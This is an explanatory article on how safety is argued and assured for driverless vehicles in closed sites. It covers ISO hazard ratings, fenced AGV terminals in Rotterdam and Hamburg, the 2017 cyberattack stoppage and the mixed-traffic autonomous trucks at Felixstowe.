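# Autonomous vehicles in closed sites: safety and assurance in ports, depots and other restricted places

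## What a closed site is and how its safety is argued

A closed site is a place where one organisation decides who may enter and how traffic moves, usually a container terminal, bus or parcel depot, quarry, mine or warehouse. Driverless trucks, container carriers, vans and buses work in these places. They carry containers from quay to stack, haul rock to a crusher, or drive themselves to a washing bay or charger at the end of a shift. *Off-Highway Automated Vehicles* (Guy, Wilford and colleagues, 2021), a draft British code of practice, points out that such sites have no highway code. The site operator therefore sets the speed limits and priority at junctions, and can choose rules that suit the vehicles.

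### What the operator controls

A closed site is a place whose operator controls entry, layout, ground condition, training and traffic rules such as speed limits and routes. Hutchison Ports ECT Delta, which runs a container terminal in Rotterdam, admits only designated traffic to its quay and limits speed there to 30 km/h. HPA's *Truck Driver Information Handbook* requires hauliers visiting the automated cranes at an Australian terminal to keep to 20 km/h, stay in the lane they have chosen and not walk about.

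A small change in the condition of the ground can stop a driverless vehicle. Guy and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs a gap 5 metres wide and meets one that overgrown bushes have narrowed to 4.9 metres. A human driver would drive through, but the machine stops at every pass until a remote operator lets it proceed. An operator who grants permission all day may stop checking whether the path is clear.

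Sites are closed to different degrees. Terminals fence off their automated crane yards, but truck drivers from outside come right up to the fence. Baltic Hub (2025), a terminal operator in Gdańsk, has a safety cable in the yellow fence around its automatic stacking yards. Touching the cable stops the crane at once, and a driver who does so without good reason faces a penalty.

A bus depot can be harder to close off. Eigerplatz, the main depot of Bern's transport company Bernmobil, is private property, and a technology vendor concluded that buses could park themselves inside it without public-road approval, provided Bernmobil defined operating limits and emergency procedures. But a public corridor runs through the building, and buses reach the upper level over a short stretch of public road, according to Sustainable Bus' *Autonomous manoeuvres in depots*. The vendor had only assessed the site,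 and no driverless bus was in service there yet. In Austin, Texas, engineers demonstrated an automated 40-foot electric bus in a working depot, where it had to manoeuvre around pedestrians and parked vehicles, according to Bus-News' *US automated electric bus demonstrated in active depot in Austin*.

Quarries admit customers as well as staff. *S28*, a sheet on visitors from the quarrying trade site Agg-Net, requires them to sign in at the office, keep to the displayed speed limit and give way to dumpers and loading shovels. *Traffic Management*, from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, recommends visitor parking and the separation of pedestrians from vehicles. *Health and safety at quarries* (2013), from the HSA's British counterpart, the HSE, explains that British quarry regulations also protect people who live nearby or pass by.

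Emergencies bring in people who do not normally work among the machines. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises that someone from the autonomous mining team brief rescuers before they enter the area and, if necessary, escort them. A site designed only for machines may also be more hazardous for people to enter. Guy and colleagues describe a mine shaft whose vehicles need neither lighting nor ventilation, so anyone going in to recover one would need a torch and perhaps breathing apparatus. A safety argument that relies on keeping people out therefore also has to cover the times when the operator lets people in.

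### Guided vehicles and autonomous trucks

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows routes that a central control system sets, usually along fixed markers or a stored map. An autonomous truck detects its surroundings with its own sensors and responds to them with its own software. The Department of Mines and Petroleum makes a similar distinction in its glossary, where an automatic machine follows well-defined rules and an autonomous one carries out its tasks, within a defined set of operations, without human intervention or direct control.

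The difference affects what an operator has to prove. AGVs often carry a bumper or scanner that stops them when something is in the way, but the safety case for an AGV fleet can rest largely on an empty, fenced area where the vehicles meet only one another. Autonomous trucks often work among human drivers or people on foot, and there the operator must also show that the truck will detect them and react in time. Many systems combine the two approaches. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) analyses a parcel depot in which a central computer sends each delivery van its path ten times a second, much as it would for an AGV, while the van's own radar and camera detect nearby obstacles.

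### Operating limits, safe states and the safety case

Every driverless system works only under certain conditions. Engineers call the stated conditions, such as place, speed, weather and other traffic, its operational design domain (ODD). *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of an ODD limited to motorways without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h. It treats the ODD as a subset of the operational domain, which covers all the terrain, weather and traffic in which vehicles move. The operator of a closed site can restrict the operational domain until it fits inside the ODD, which a designer cannot do on a public road.

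Guy and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that can detect fixed objects and stop for them but cannot detect moving ones, such as people. In mixed traffic it would need another system, or a person, to spot pedestrians. Behind access control (fences, gates, interlocks and procedures that keep people away), its existing abilities may be enough. A geofence is a weaker barrier against people because it is a software boundary that limits where the vehicle may go, and a person can cross it without noticing. Guy and colleagues therefore suggest a light pedestrian fence alongside it.

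When something fails, the vehicle should reach a safe state, meaning it can do no harm and stays that way until someone deliberately restarts it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum uses a looser definition, under which equipment may keep running so long as a hazardous event is unlikely. Stopping is the obvious way to reach a safe state, but it can endanger or delay others. Guy and colleagues note that if the lead vehicle of a tight convoy brakes hard, it may endanger those behind. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, recall a robotaxi that halted on streetcar tracks in San Francisco and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Restarting can also be dangerous, and the department's list of mining risks includes a remote operator setting a vehicle moving without knowing what is around it.

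A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Because the place is part of the claim, a case that holds for one yard proves little about another with different gates, slopes or radio coverage. Guy and colleagues want operators to check the vehicle's limits again whenever the activity or the worksite changes. They apply the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means the operator adopts every safety measure unless its cost and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Where a full safety case is not feasible, they ask for at least a recorded risk assessment.

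### Rating a hazard: a van and a pedestrian

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from functional safety, which deals with harm from malfunctions, such as a brake that fails or a message that arrives late. It doesn't cover a vehicle that works as designed but misjudges a scene. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that problem, as Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues explain in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

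Work under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts ask what would happen if each of the vehicle's functions were missing, excessive, insufficient or intermittent. They rate the hazards they find and set safety goals to deal with them.

Take a delivery van that drives itself across a depot yard. One of its functions is to brake, the malfunction is a loss of braking, and the hazardous event is that the van hits a worker. The analyst rates that event on three scales, whose classes appear in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020):

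- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure is the probability of the situation arising in normal use, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
- Controllability runs from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must build the safety function, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A is QM (quality management), which means that ordinary good practice is enough. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) gives the full table of combinations, but adding the ratings gives the same results, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. A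 total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

Suppose the van travels at 25 mph, a speed at which Pandey and colleagues expect life-threatening injuries, so severity is S3. People cross the yard now and then, so exposure is E3, the starting value for parking scenarios in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for automated hazard analysis. There is no driver to intervene and the worker has little time to jump clear, so controllability is C3. The total is 9, or ASIL C. Now suppose the operator fences the yard and admits people only when the vans have stopped. A person will rarely be in the van's path, so exposure drops to E1 and the total to 7, or ASIL A. Severity and controllability don't change, because a collision would be just as deadly and no easier to avoid. Slowing the van would instead reduce severity.

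| Yard and speed | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 25 mph | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Fenced, 25 mph | S3 | E1 | C3 | 7 | ASIL A |
| Open, below 10 mph | S2 | E3 | C3 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Fenced, below 10 mph | S2 | E1 | C3 | 6 | QM |

Another analyst might well choose different classes, since all three scales require judgement. The classes also fall in the depot study, where restricted access lowers the strictest goals from C to A with no change in speed.

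The lower rating is valid only while the fence controls access. If someone props the gate open, exposure goes back to E3, but the van still has brakes built to ASIL A. Guy and colleagues note more generally that an existing barrier can become a safety control once the vehicles are automated, so a change to its specification matters more than it used to. Access control moves part of the burden of safety from the van to the site, so somebody has to maintain the fence as a safety control.

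Controllability is the hardest of the three to apply to a driverless vehicle. ISO 26262 defines it by the timely reactions of a driver, and Shinde and colleagues argue that it can't be applied directly to a vehicle without one. The usual response is to assume C3, as in the example, which pushes ratings up. Shinde and colleagues propose also measuring how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup that brings it to a safe state in time, and how well people nearby can anticipate its movements. Their proposal is addressed to standards bodies and is not current practice. The second measure seems promising for closed sites, where an operator can teach workers which way the vans go.

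Machinery standards use comparable scales, the Performance Level (a to e) and the Safety Integrity Level (1 to 4). A later letter or higher number means the safety function must be more dependable. A gate interlock or a crane's emergency stop would normally have one of these ratings instead of an ASIL.

### Models, simulations and live twins

Operators can also gather evidence on a computer, though people use the terms for this loosely. A digital model, such as a design drawing of a car, describes a vehicle or site but has no automatic link to the real thing. A simulation runs such a model forward in time, for example to find out whether two trucks that meet at a junction can both stop. A digital twin is a model that uses data to stay matched to the real vehicle or site.

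Many researchers use a stricter test, which *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) lays out. If data flow automatically from the real system to the model but not back, they call the model a digital shadow. A car's dashboard display would qualify. They call the model a twin only if a change in it also changes the real system. The model may send back a recommendation or a correction, or control the system directly, according to *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026). In everyday usage, people often present a shadow as a twin, as *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024) notes.

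For safety, the direction in which data flows matters more than what the model is called. A simulation can reveal a bad layout before anything moves. A live display can alert a supervisor that a truck has left its path. The supervisor watches driverless vehicles from a distance and can stop them but does not drive them. Once the model sends commands, an error in it can move a truck, so the hazard analysis has to cover the model too.

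### Who carries the duty

Four parties share responsibility for safety. The vehicle maker designs the machine and states its limits. The system integrator, which may be the maker, an outside firm or the site operator, combines the vehicles, sensors, network and control software into one system. The Department of Mines and Petroleum groups makers and integrators as "system builders" and expects them to tell the operator about any risk that remains in their design.

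The site operator has the most duties. It assesses the site, writes safe working procedures, trains everyone who may come near the vehicles and audits any radios or servers that it supplies. The workplace regulator oversees the operator. Under the mining law in force in 2015, Western Australian companies had to submit a project management plan before introducing autonomous machines, and to report any vehicle that left its area through a malfunction or failed to stop on command. The state's present regulator, WorkSafe WA, also expects a traffic management plan, which it covers in *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, updated in August 2026.

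Road vehicles need official approval before they go into service. Guy and colleagues found in 2021 that most off-highway automated vehicles had no equivalent standard to meet before sale, so operators had to rely heavily on their own acceptance tests on site.

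## Fenced container terminals: Rotterdam and Hamburg

On 25 June 1993 the terminal operator ECT opened the Delta/Sea-Land Terminal on the Maasvlakte, at the seaward end of Rotterdam's port. It was the first automated container terminal in the world, according to ECT's *Opening DSL 25 juni 1993*. AGVs carried containers between the quay cranes and the stack, the yard where containers wait for their next ship, truck or train, and automatic cranes worked the stack. ECT had five years to develop the vehicles and build the terminal. Its project staff had seen an AGV in a Mercedes factory, but ECT recalls in an interview that the machine was not designed to carry 30 to 40 tonnes outdoors in salty air. From the summer of 1988 engineers tested one AGV and one stacking crane separately, then together, and the first trial ships moored in late 1992. A crane team at the new terminal needed three people,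 compared with eight at a conventional one.

The first fleet had 58 AGVs, according to *A career review of AGVs*, which the Fraunhofer researcher Johann Bergmann wrote for the Hamburg terminal operator HHLA. Each weighed about 14 tonnes, had no driver's cab and could carry two 20-foot containers or one longer one. ECT has since renewed the fleet. It asked the Dutch VDL Group to develop a replacement model at the end of 2009, according to Global Trailer's *Guided by the light* (2021). In 2011 Gottwald, which had built the originals, was supplying another 22, according to PortNews' *Rotterdam terminal updates AGVs* (2011). ECT also runs the nearby Euromax terminal, for which it ordered 96 diesel-electric AGVs in 2005. PortNews reports that battery-powered vehicles will work alongside them.

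HHLA's Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg began operating in 2002 with the same basic technology. It retired its last diesel AGV in late 2023 and now has 95 battery-powered ones, according to HHLA's *Farewell to fossil fuels* (2023). Bergmann counts about 15 terminals worldwide that use AGVs, nearly all on sites laid out for the purpose.

The safety argument for these terminals is that people and AGVs do not share space, so an AGV has nobody to hit. The Maritime Executive's *Safety and the container terminal business* credits automated terminals with near-zero accidents for this reason alone. Separation removes a serious hazard. ICHCA, a cargo-handling association, analysed almost 500 incidents over 25 years and found that collisions between pedestrians and mobile equipment were the second most common cause of death among shore workers, according to Forkliftaction's *ICHCA reveals data on fatal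 workplace accidents* (2025). But the argument holds only while the space is empty, and people sometimes enter it at a working terminal.

### How an AGV gets from quay to stack

*Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) describes three layers of software that move containers in ports in general. The terminal operating system plans the work and creates each job, such as taking a particular container from a quay crane to a particular lane of the stack. The equipment control system turns jobs into movements by coordinating the vehicles, applying traffic rules and resolving deadlocks. The AGV's onboard computer then steers and accelerates the vehicle and reports its position and job status by radio.

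AGVs at Delta find their position with transponders, small radio tags set in the ground in a grid, two metres apart. An antenna on the vehicle reads each tag, whose exact location surveyors have measured. Between tags, the computer estimates the position from the vehicle's acceleration, a method called inertial navigation. If the acceleration sensor has a constant error *b*, the estimate drifts by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. With an illustrative error of 0.05 m/s² and speed of 5 m/s, the AGV reaches the next tag in 0.4 seconds and has drifted 4 millimetres. After ten seconds without a tag, it would be 2.5 metres out, most of the way into the next lane.

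A vehicle that misses several tags in a row has to stop. The tags make the pavement part of the navigation system, so maintaining the pavement affects safety as well as smooth running. Witteveen+Bos' *Asset management for Europe Container Terminals* reports that the quality of ECT's infrastructure is declining as the terminals age.

The control system also has to keep the AGVs apart, usually by reservation. The software divides lanes and crossings into short stretches and assigns each stretch to one vehicle at a time. An AGV drives only to the end of the last stretch it holds. If another vehicle occupies the next stretch, the AGV slows down and waits until that vehicle has reported leaving. Reservation can cause deadlocks, in which one AGV holds a crossing and waits for a lane while the AGV in that lane waits for the crossing. The software must either prevent such loops or reroute one of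 the vehicles.

Reservation works only if an AGV can stop within the stretch it has reserved, so speed and brakes are critical. *Recommended Minimum Safety Features for Container Yard Equipment*, by the insurer TT Club and two industry associations, recommends a dependable speed sensor to prevent uncontrolled high speed. It also recommends automatic brake checks at fixed intervals and a yearly test of stopping distance, because brakes wear.

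Laser scanners on the vehicle detect obstacles that the control system has no record of, such as a fallen object or a person, and send the drive system separate signals to slow down and to stop. *Collision Prevention at Ports & Terminals* (2026), a paper from the port equipment makers' association PEMA, puts the dependable range of safety-certified outdoor scanners at up to 4 metres for those that scan a single plane and up to 20 metres for those that scan several.

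Those ranges limit the safe speed of an AGV that relies on scanners alone. Stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is braking. If a loaded AGV brakes at 1 m/s², it can stop within 4 metres from about 10 km/h and within 20 metres from about 23 km/h. Allowing for reaction time, both speeds would be rather lower. A bumper acts only on contact, so it is little help on a fast vehicle that weighs 14 tonnes empty. The fence lets the AGVs drive faster than their sensors alone would justify.

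### Opening the fence for a technician

Fencing, concrete blocks or crash barriers surround almost the whole stack at ECT's terminals, and the remaining openings are secured, according to the company's traffic rules, the *Bedrijfsverkeersreglement* (2024). A gate in such a fence protects people only if it is linked to the machines behind it. TT Club and its partners describe this link, called an interlock, for stacking cranes. The gate closes by itself and will not open while the crane is working, and the crane will not work while the gate is open. Ideally, the gate stays locked until all dangerous movement has stopped.

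For AGVs, the same recommendations cover only features of the vehicle, such as brakes, position detection and fire protection. They include no gate, so the site operator has to design the entrance to the AGV area. Stopping one crane to let a technician in causes little disruption, but stopping the whole fleet for one broken-down vehicle would halt work on the quay.

APM Terminals' *Safe operation* explains how the company handles this at Maasvlakte II, another automated terminal in Rotterdam. A fence surrounds the entire automatic area, but employees and contractors regularly have to enter it for maintenance and other reasons. They follow a strict procedure, and the control system blocks off part of the area and notifies the AGVs not to enter it. Technicians work inside the blocked part while the AGVs keep operating outside it. A later software update let the system block a smaller part.

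Once the technician is inside the fence, the protection is in effect a temporary geofence. Someone has to draw it around the right lane, every vehicle has to obey it, and it has to stay in force until the last person has left. If the software that routes the AGVs also maintains the geofence, one fault could both send a vehicle in and cancel the instruction that should have kept it out. A smaller geofence makes entry less disruptive, which gives people less reason to cut the procedure short, but it can also bring moving AGVs closer to the people at work.

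Such entries are routine. At Altenwerder, 150 maintenance staff, including a fault-clearance service, work in shifts, according to Hafen Hamburg, the port's marketing organisation. Much of their work takes place in workshops, but someone has to go to an AGV that has failed in its lane.

### What ISO 3691-4 covers

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, also distinguishes between keeping people out and protecting those who are inside. Its second edition (ISO, 2023) defines several kinds of zone according to who can enter them. The definitions do not mention ports, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation of how they apply to a terminal.

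| Zone | Definition in brief | Possible terminal example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating zone | Defined area in which a truck operates | The AGV lanes as a whole |
| Operating hazard zone | Part of the operating zone where a person can be exposed to a hazard, such as a load transfer area | The spot where a crane sets a box on an AGV |
| Restricted zone | Enclosed space intended to keep out unauthorised people | The AGV area while trained technicians are inside |
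| Confined zone | Enclosed space intended to keep out everyone | The AGV area in normal running |
| Public zone | Space open to people without training or instruction | A road outside the gate |

The zone determines how fast a vehicle may go and what it must detect. According to *A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide to the standard's first edition by the certification company TÜV Rheinland, a truck with more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead may travel at its rated speed as long as its person detection is active. If the detection is switched off, the limit falls to 0.3 m/s, about 1 km/h, and the area counts as an operating hazard zone, which needs floor markings or extra warnings. Both the person detection and the brake control must reach Performance Level d, the second-highest of five levels. In confined zones, vehicles may run with reduced protective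 measures, according to Fabrico, a vendor. If an AGV fleet relies on that allowance, it no longer meets the condition for it once a technician is let in.

Even with full detection, the truck is only required to stop before it touches a stationary person in its path. TÜV Rheinland notes that the standard does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. A technician walking around a disabled AGV could easily do either.

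Terminal AGVs appear to fall under ISO 3691-4. ISO names automated guided vehicles as an example of the trucks it covers, and Tiusanen and colleagues list it as the AGV standard in their study of port machinery. The standard can apply outdoors, since TÜV Rheinland gives normal outdoor conditions as extending down to -20°C. It does not cover the additional hazards of severe conditions, so a terminal that keeps working in extreme weather has to assess those itself. It also excludes trucks made before its publication, such as the vehicles Euromax contracted for in 2005. A draft revision, *prEN ISO 3691-4*, appeared in 2026, according to the Estonian standards body EVS.

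### Lashers, truck drivers and the edges of the zone

People work at the points where containers enter and leave the AGV area. At the quay these are the lashers, who secure containers to the ship and handle the twistlocks, the fittings that lock containers together at the corners. Some cranes have a raised platform where lashers can handle twistlocks away from traffic, but the crane also lowers its load onto it.

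PEMA describes an "optical safety door" for such a platform. A fence closes off every other way in, and a curtain of light beams covers the entrance. When the lasher steps through the beams, the crane stops raising or lowering the container. It can start again only after the lasher has handled the twistlocks, stepped back out and pressed a reset button that is out of reach from the danger area. The beams detect that someone has gone in, but the system relies on the person pressing the button to check that the platform is clear, for example when two lashers have gone in and only one has come out. PEMA adds that many collision-prevention technologies for ports do not yet appear in national or international standards.

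Altenwerder reduced the overlap by using cranes with two trolleys. One moves the container between the ship and a platform on the crane, and the other moves it between the platform and the AGV. Bergmann writes that the container's journey from the second trolley to its pickup by the yard crane is largely automatic and needs no terminal staff on the spot.

On the land side, road trucks pull up to the stack and a crane lowers containers onto them. TT Club and its partners recommend sensors or pressure-sensitive mats, together with a confirmation button, to ensure that the driver is standing in a safe place. If the driver is not, the crane's functions stop. These safeguards matter more because the drivers are often the least trained people on site. Visitors to Euromax must complete a safety instruction and answer questions before entering, but truck drivers who come to load or unload a container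 are exempt, according to ECT's *Veilig en beveiligd* (2026), a leaflet for visitors and drivers.

Tiusanen and colleagues think full automation is safer than mixed traffic, in which driverless vehicles share space with people and human drivers, as they do at Felixstowe in England. But they expect small and medium-sized ports to need mixed traffic. Bergmann also thinks AGVs may one day share their area with manned vehicles and drive up to external trucks. They would then need ways to find their position besides transponders, such as laser scanning, cameras and satellite navigation.

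### The accident record

Bergmann writes that no serious accidents involving AGVs "have been recorded", and no investigation of an injury inside a container terminal's AGV zone appears to be public. That is encouraging after more than thirty years, but Bergmann gives no source, and operators could easily keep minor injuries or near misses in their own files. The death of a warehouse worker, covered in a later section, is better documented than anything from a port.

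The clean record is also weaker evidence of safe maintenance than it seems. AGVs have driven nearly all their hours with nobody in their way, so those hours show that the fence works. Judging the entry procedure requires knowing how many times people have gone in. After *n* entries without an accident, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the accident rate is about 3/*n*. A terminal that had logged 3,000 entries without an injury could therefore rule out a risk above about 1 in 1,000 per entry, which is a lenient target for a job that people do every week. Operators could make a much stronger case for the procedure by publishing the number of entries and the errors they caught.

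### Central control and the 2017 stoppage

Every AGV depends on the same control system, so a failure of that system stops them all. The NotPetya malware attack on the Danish shipping group Maersk on 27 June 2017 showed this risk in Rotterdam. Lloyd's List's *Maersk suffers massive cyber attack* reported that the group's terminal company, APM Terminals, had to halt Maasvlakte II. The next day Maersk's chief operating officer, Vincent Clerc, said that the attack had forced some of its terminals worldwide to run on manual systems and that both Rotterdam terminals were "still affected", according to *Cyberattack blocks Maersk terminals* (2017).

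By Friday 30 June 2017, after a ransomware attack, the older of APM Terminals' two Rotterdam terminals had partly reopened, but only for trucks delivering exports, while the automated one, Maasvlakte II, remained completely closed, according to NL Times' *Ransomware-hit Rotterdam port terminal reopens; Few Dutch businesses claim damages* (2017). On Sunday, APM Terminals said that all its terminals had resumed work and that Maasvlakte II would be able to deliver imports from Monday 3 July (Fortune, 2017). Delays continued, so Maersk and its partner MSC diverted four ships from APM Terminals to ECT between late July and mid-August, according to Offshore Energy's *2M Partners Divert Ships from APMTR*.

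Having no drivers to fall back on may partly explain why the automated terminal took longer to recover, but a comparison of two terminals is weak evidence. The Maritime Executive's *APM-Run Terminal May Have Had Cyber Loopholes* (2017) traces both closures to lost access to records of who owned the cargo and where it was going. Without those records, drivers could not have sent the containers to the right place either.

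These accounts describe a commercial failure, with idle cranes and late ships, and report no collisions. Losing central control of a fenced AGV fleet should be safe as long as each vehicle stops when its instructions cease. A control system that keeps running with wrong data is more dangerous, because it could reserve the same stretch of lane for two vehicles or reopen the area blocked off around a technician. Separating office computers from vehicle control is therefore a safety measure too. The Maritime Executive cites a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* that, as late as 2015, the operating system at Maasvlakte II lacked antivirus protection, penetration testing and firewall separation, and that security experts were still issuing warnings in 2016.

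## Felixstowe: driverless trucks among human drivers

Felixstowe is the UK's largest container port. Its driverless trucks share the terminal with human drivers, whereas the AGVs in Rotterdam and Hamburg run behind a fence. *UK ports must move beyond automation trials to seize a global opportunity* (Cracknell, 2026) says that more than 95 per cent of British ports have old infrastructure and little room to build. Cracknell, who works for Zenzic, a government-backed body that promotes self-driving vehicles, expects such ports to automate gradually and in mixed traffic. Without a fence, the safety argument depends more on the vehicle and on how the people around it behave.

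### From two trucks to a hundred

Hutchison Ports, which runs Felixstowe, brought in two battery-powered trucks for a trial in December 2022, according to the BBC's *Port of Felixstowe agrees deal for 100 autonomous trucks*. The Shanghai company Westwell makes them. Multimodal's *Port of Felixstowe deploys first autonomous trucks* reported that the trucks had been through a testing programme and would first carry containers between the port's Trinity and North Rail terminals.

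In June 2023, after a tender and an evaluation, the port agreed to buy 100 more, with deliveries due to start that September (Logistics Matters, *100 autonomous port truck deal*, 2023). The port told Highways News that its first 34 trucks went into service at Trinity in early 2025 (*Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet*). It ordered another 34 in September 2025. A third order in July 2026 will take the fleet to 100 (Salisbury, *Port of Felixstowe expands autonomous truck fleet to 100*, 2026).

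Cracknell dates the operation from June 2023, the month of the contract, which would give it more than three years of service by late 2026. By the port's own dates, the large fleet had at most about two. Port Technology's *Port of Felixstowe receives two Westwell autonomous trucks* reported that the port would upgrade the first 34 trucks with the second batch's improvements, including better lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Experience with the old sensors is therefore only partial evidence about the new ones.

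A fleet management system holds a digital map of the port and directs each truck. The truck locates itself on the map by satellite positioning and detects its surroundings with lidar and cameras. Multimodal gives the positioning accuracy as 2 centimetres. In mixed traffic, how reliably the truck detects a person or another vehicle matters more, but neither the port nor Westwell appears to have published a figure for that.

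The AGVs in Rotterdam avoid one another by reserving stretches of lane, which works because the same software controls every vehicle. At Felixstowe, a human driver can enter a stretch that the software has reserved for another truck. The driverless trucks therefore signal their next move to drivers with lights and audible alerts, according to Port Technology. They also have to use their sensors to respond to anyone who does something unexpected.

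A private 5G network links the trucks to the control systems and the rest of the terminal, according to Trans.info's *Felixstowe to expand autonomous truck fleet to 100 units*. Truck & Driver's *Port of Felixstowe doubles down on autonomous trucks* (2025) reports that Clemence Cheng, the port's chief executive, credits the network with making the fleet's expansion possible. Because the sensors are on board, a truck that loses its connection should still detect obstacles. The port has not explained what a truck does after losing its connection, and a sudden stop in a shared lane could endanger the driver behind.

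### What the port has and has not published

The trucks stay on private land, so they come under workplace law. Zenzic's overview of the law as of 1 March 2026, *CAM Legal Landscape: Off-Highway* (CAM means connected and automated mobility), treats health and safety law as the most significant area for ports and considers the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 only as an analogy. The Health and Safety at Work Act and its regulations require the port to assess the risks of the trucks, but not to publish the assessment. No risk assessment or safety case for Felixstowe appears to be public.

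Westwell's press release, *Westwell Delivers 2nd Batch of Autonomous Trucks to the Port of Felixstowe*, describes the trucks as "cabinless", so no safety driver rides on board ready to take over. The port has not disclosed how many supervisors watch the fleet, how many trucks each one watches, or whether anyone can drive a truck remotely as well as stop it. It doesn't appear to have published a speed limit for the trucks either.

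A local news site asked the port in late 2025 whether its first 34 driverless trucks had been involved in any incidents. Nearly a month later a spokesperson replied, "We will not be commenting on this occasion", according to the site's article *Port of Felixstowe expands automation but silent on jobs*. The refusal isn't evidence of an accident, and employers must report serious injuries to HSE, the workplace regulator, whether or not they tell the press. But it leaves outsiders with little evidence for judging the trucks' safety record. Westwell claims more than 660 days of continuous operation, according to Automated Warehouse's *Westwell deploys autonomous trucks at the U.K.'s largest container port*, but a fleet could run every day and still have collisions.

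Unite, the union that represents staff at the port, told Truck & Driver in September 2025 that it had "raised a number of safety concerns which the employer has responded to". Neither side has made the concerns or the response public. Unite said the conversation was continuing, and later declined to comment to the local news site.

Press coverage of the trucks mentions no assessment by HSE. The regulator's general advice on container work predates most of the deployment, but its *Lessons learnt from container working accidents* describes a relevant case, in which a container handler struck a tally clerk who was checking containers on the quayside. The mast restricted the driver's view, and the clerk stepped into the machine's path as the driver turned to check his clearance. The clerk suffered serious head injuries but made a near-full recovery. Sensors that cover every direction might have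 prevented the accident. However, HSE's investigators also found badly organised work, poor separation of vehicles and pedestrians, too little room to manoeuvre and no effective supervision, all of which can also occur at a port with driverless trucks.

### What takes the place of the fence

The fullest public account of how Hutchison Ports manages mixed traffic is its own description of the measures at Terminal D in Laem Chabang, Thailand, where it has run Westwell trucks without separation from other traffic since 2020. Felixstowe may use similar measures, but the description does not cover it.

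Some of the protection at Laem Chabang is built into the trucks. Hutchison has set their top speed at 30 km/h, the same limit as for every other truck in the terminal. The low speed shortens the stopping distance, and the shared limit gives human drivers less reason to overtake. The trucks make an emergency stop if a vehicle breaks the traffic rules, a person appears unexpectedly, or another driver behaves aggressively.

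Other measures change the site so that fewer people are near the trucks. Stevedores now handle twistlocks at a protected station behind the quay crane instead of underneath it. The checkers who confirm each container's condition have moved from the quayside into a cabin, where they work from camera images. Hutchison has also added landmarks and traffic signs at junctions, where drivers have to judge who goes first. These help the trucks to navigate and make the layout clearer to drivers.

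The rest depends on people following rules. Hutchison requires drivers to stay inside their vehicles except in an emergency. It also introduced traffic policies for the driverless trucks and set out to train more than 30,000 truck drivers in the Laem Chabang area. This training makes the trucks' movements easier to anticipate, and Shinde and colleagues want analysts to measure how predictable vehicles are when no driver is on board. But the drivers who need training work for many outside firms, and new drivers will have to be trained as they arrive.

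Hutchison has also added software to its security cameras that detects people in restricted areas and alerts a safety team. This can help if someone wanders into a lane and is still there a minute later. It is much less useful when someone steps in front of a moving truck, unless the alert also stops the truck automatically, which Hutchison doesn't mention.

Felixstowe's newest yard cranes can run automatically, but an operator in a control room carries out the lift to or from the vehicle, according to the Suffolk Coastal Port Health Authority's *Port of Felixstowe Bolsters Operations with Arrival of New AeRTG Cranes*. This keeps a person in control when a container could land on a cab or a truck could drive off under the load. The announcement does not make clear whether driverless trucks work under these cranes.

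### Stopping from 30 km/h

The value of a 30 km/h limit depends on how far a truck travels before it stops. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and constant deceleration *a*, the distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), with a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s² on a level, dry surface, a truck travels 4.2 metres during the delay and 11.6 metres while braking, or 15.7 metres in total. The table gives the distance in metres for other speeds and rates of braking, with the same delay and surface. These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of the Felixstowe trucks.

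| Speed | Braking at 5 m/s² | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 20 km/h | 5.9 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| 30 km/h | 11.1 | 15.7 | 38.9 |

Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h roughly halves the stopping distance, so a lower speed limit at a crossing is very effective. The braking rate matters just as much, and it changes with the load. A terminal tractor can go from no load to 40 tonnes in an instant, Ross James, director of solutions at the software company Oxa, told Jackson in *Oxa at the Port of Tyne*. Suppose a tractor and trailer weigh 15 tonnes empty and brake at 3 m/s². With a 40-tonne load and the same braking force, they would brake at only 0.8 m/s² and need about 47 metres to stop from 30 km/h. The software therefore has to account for the load and brake harder when the trailer is full, as far as the brakes and tyres allow.

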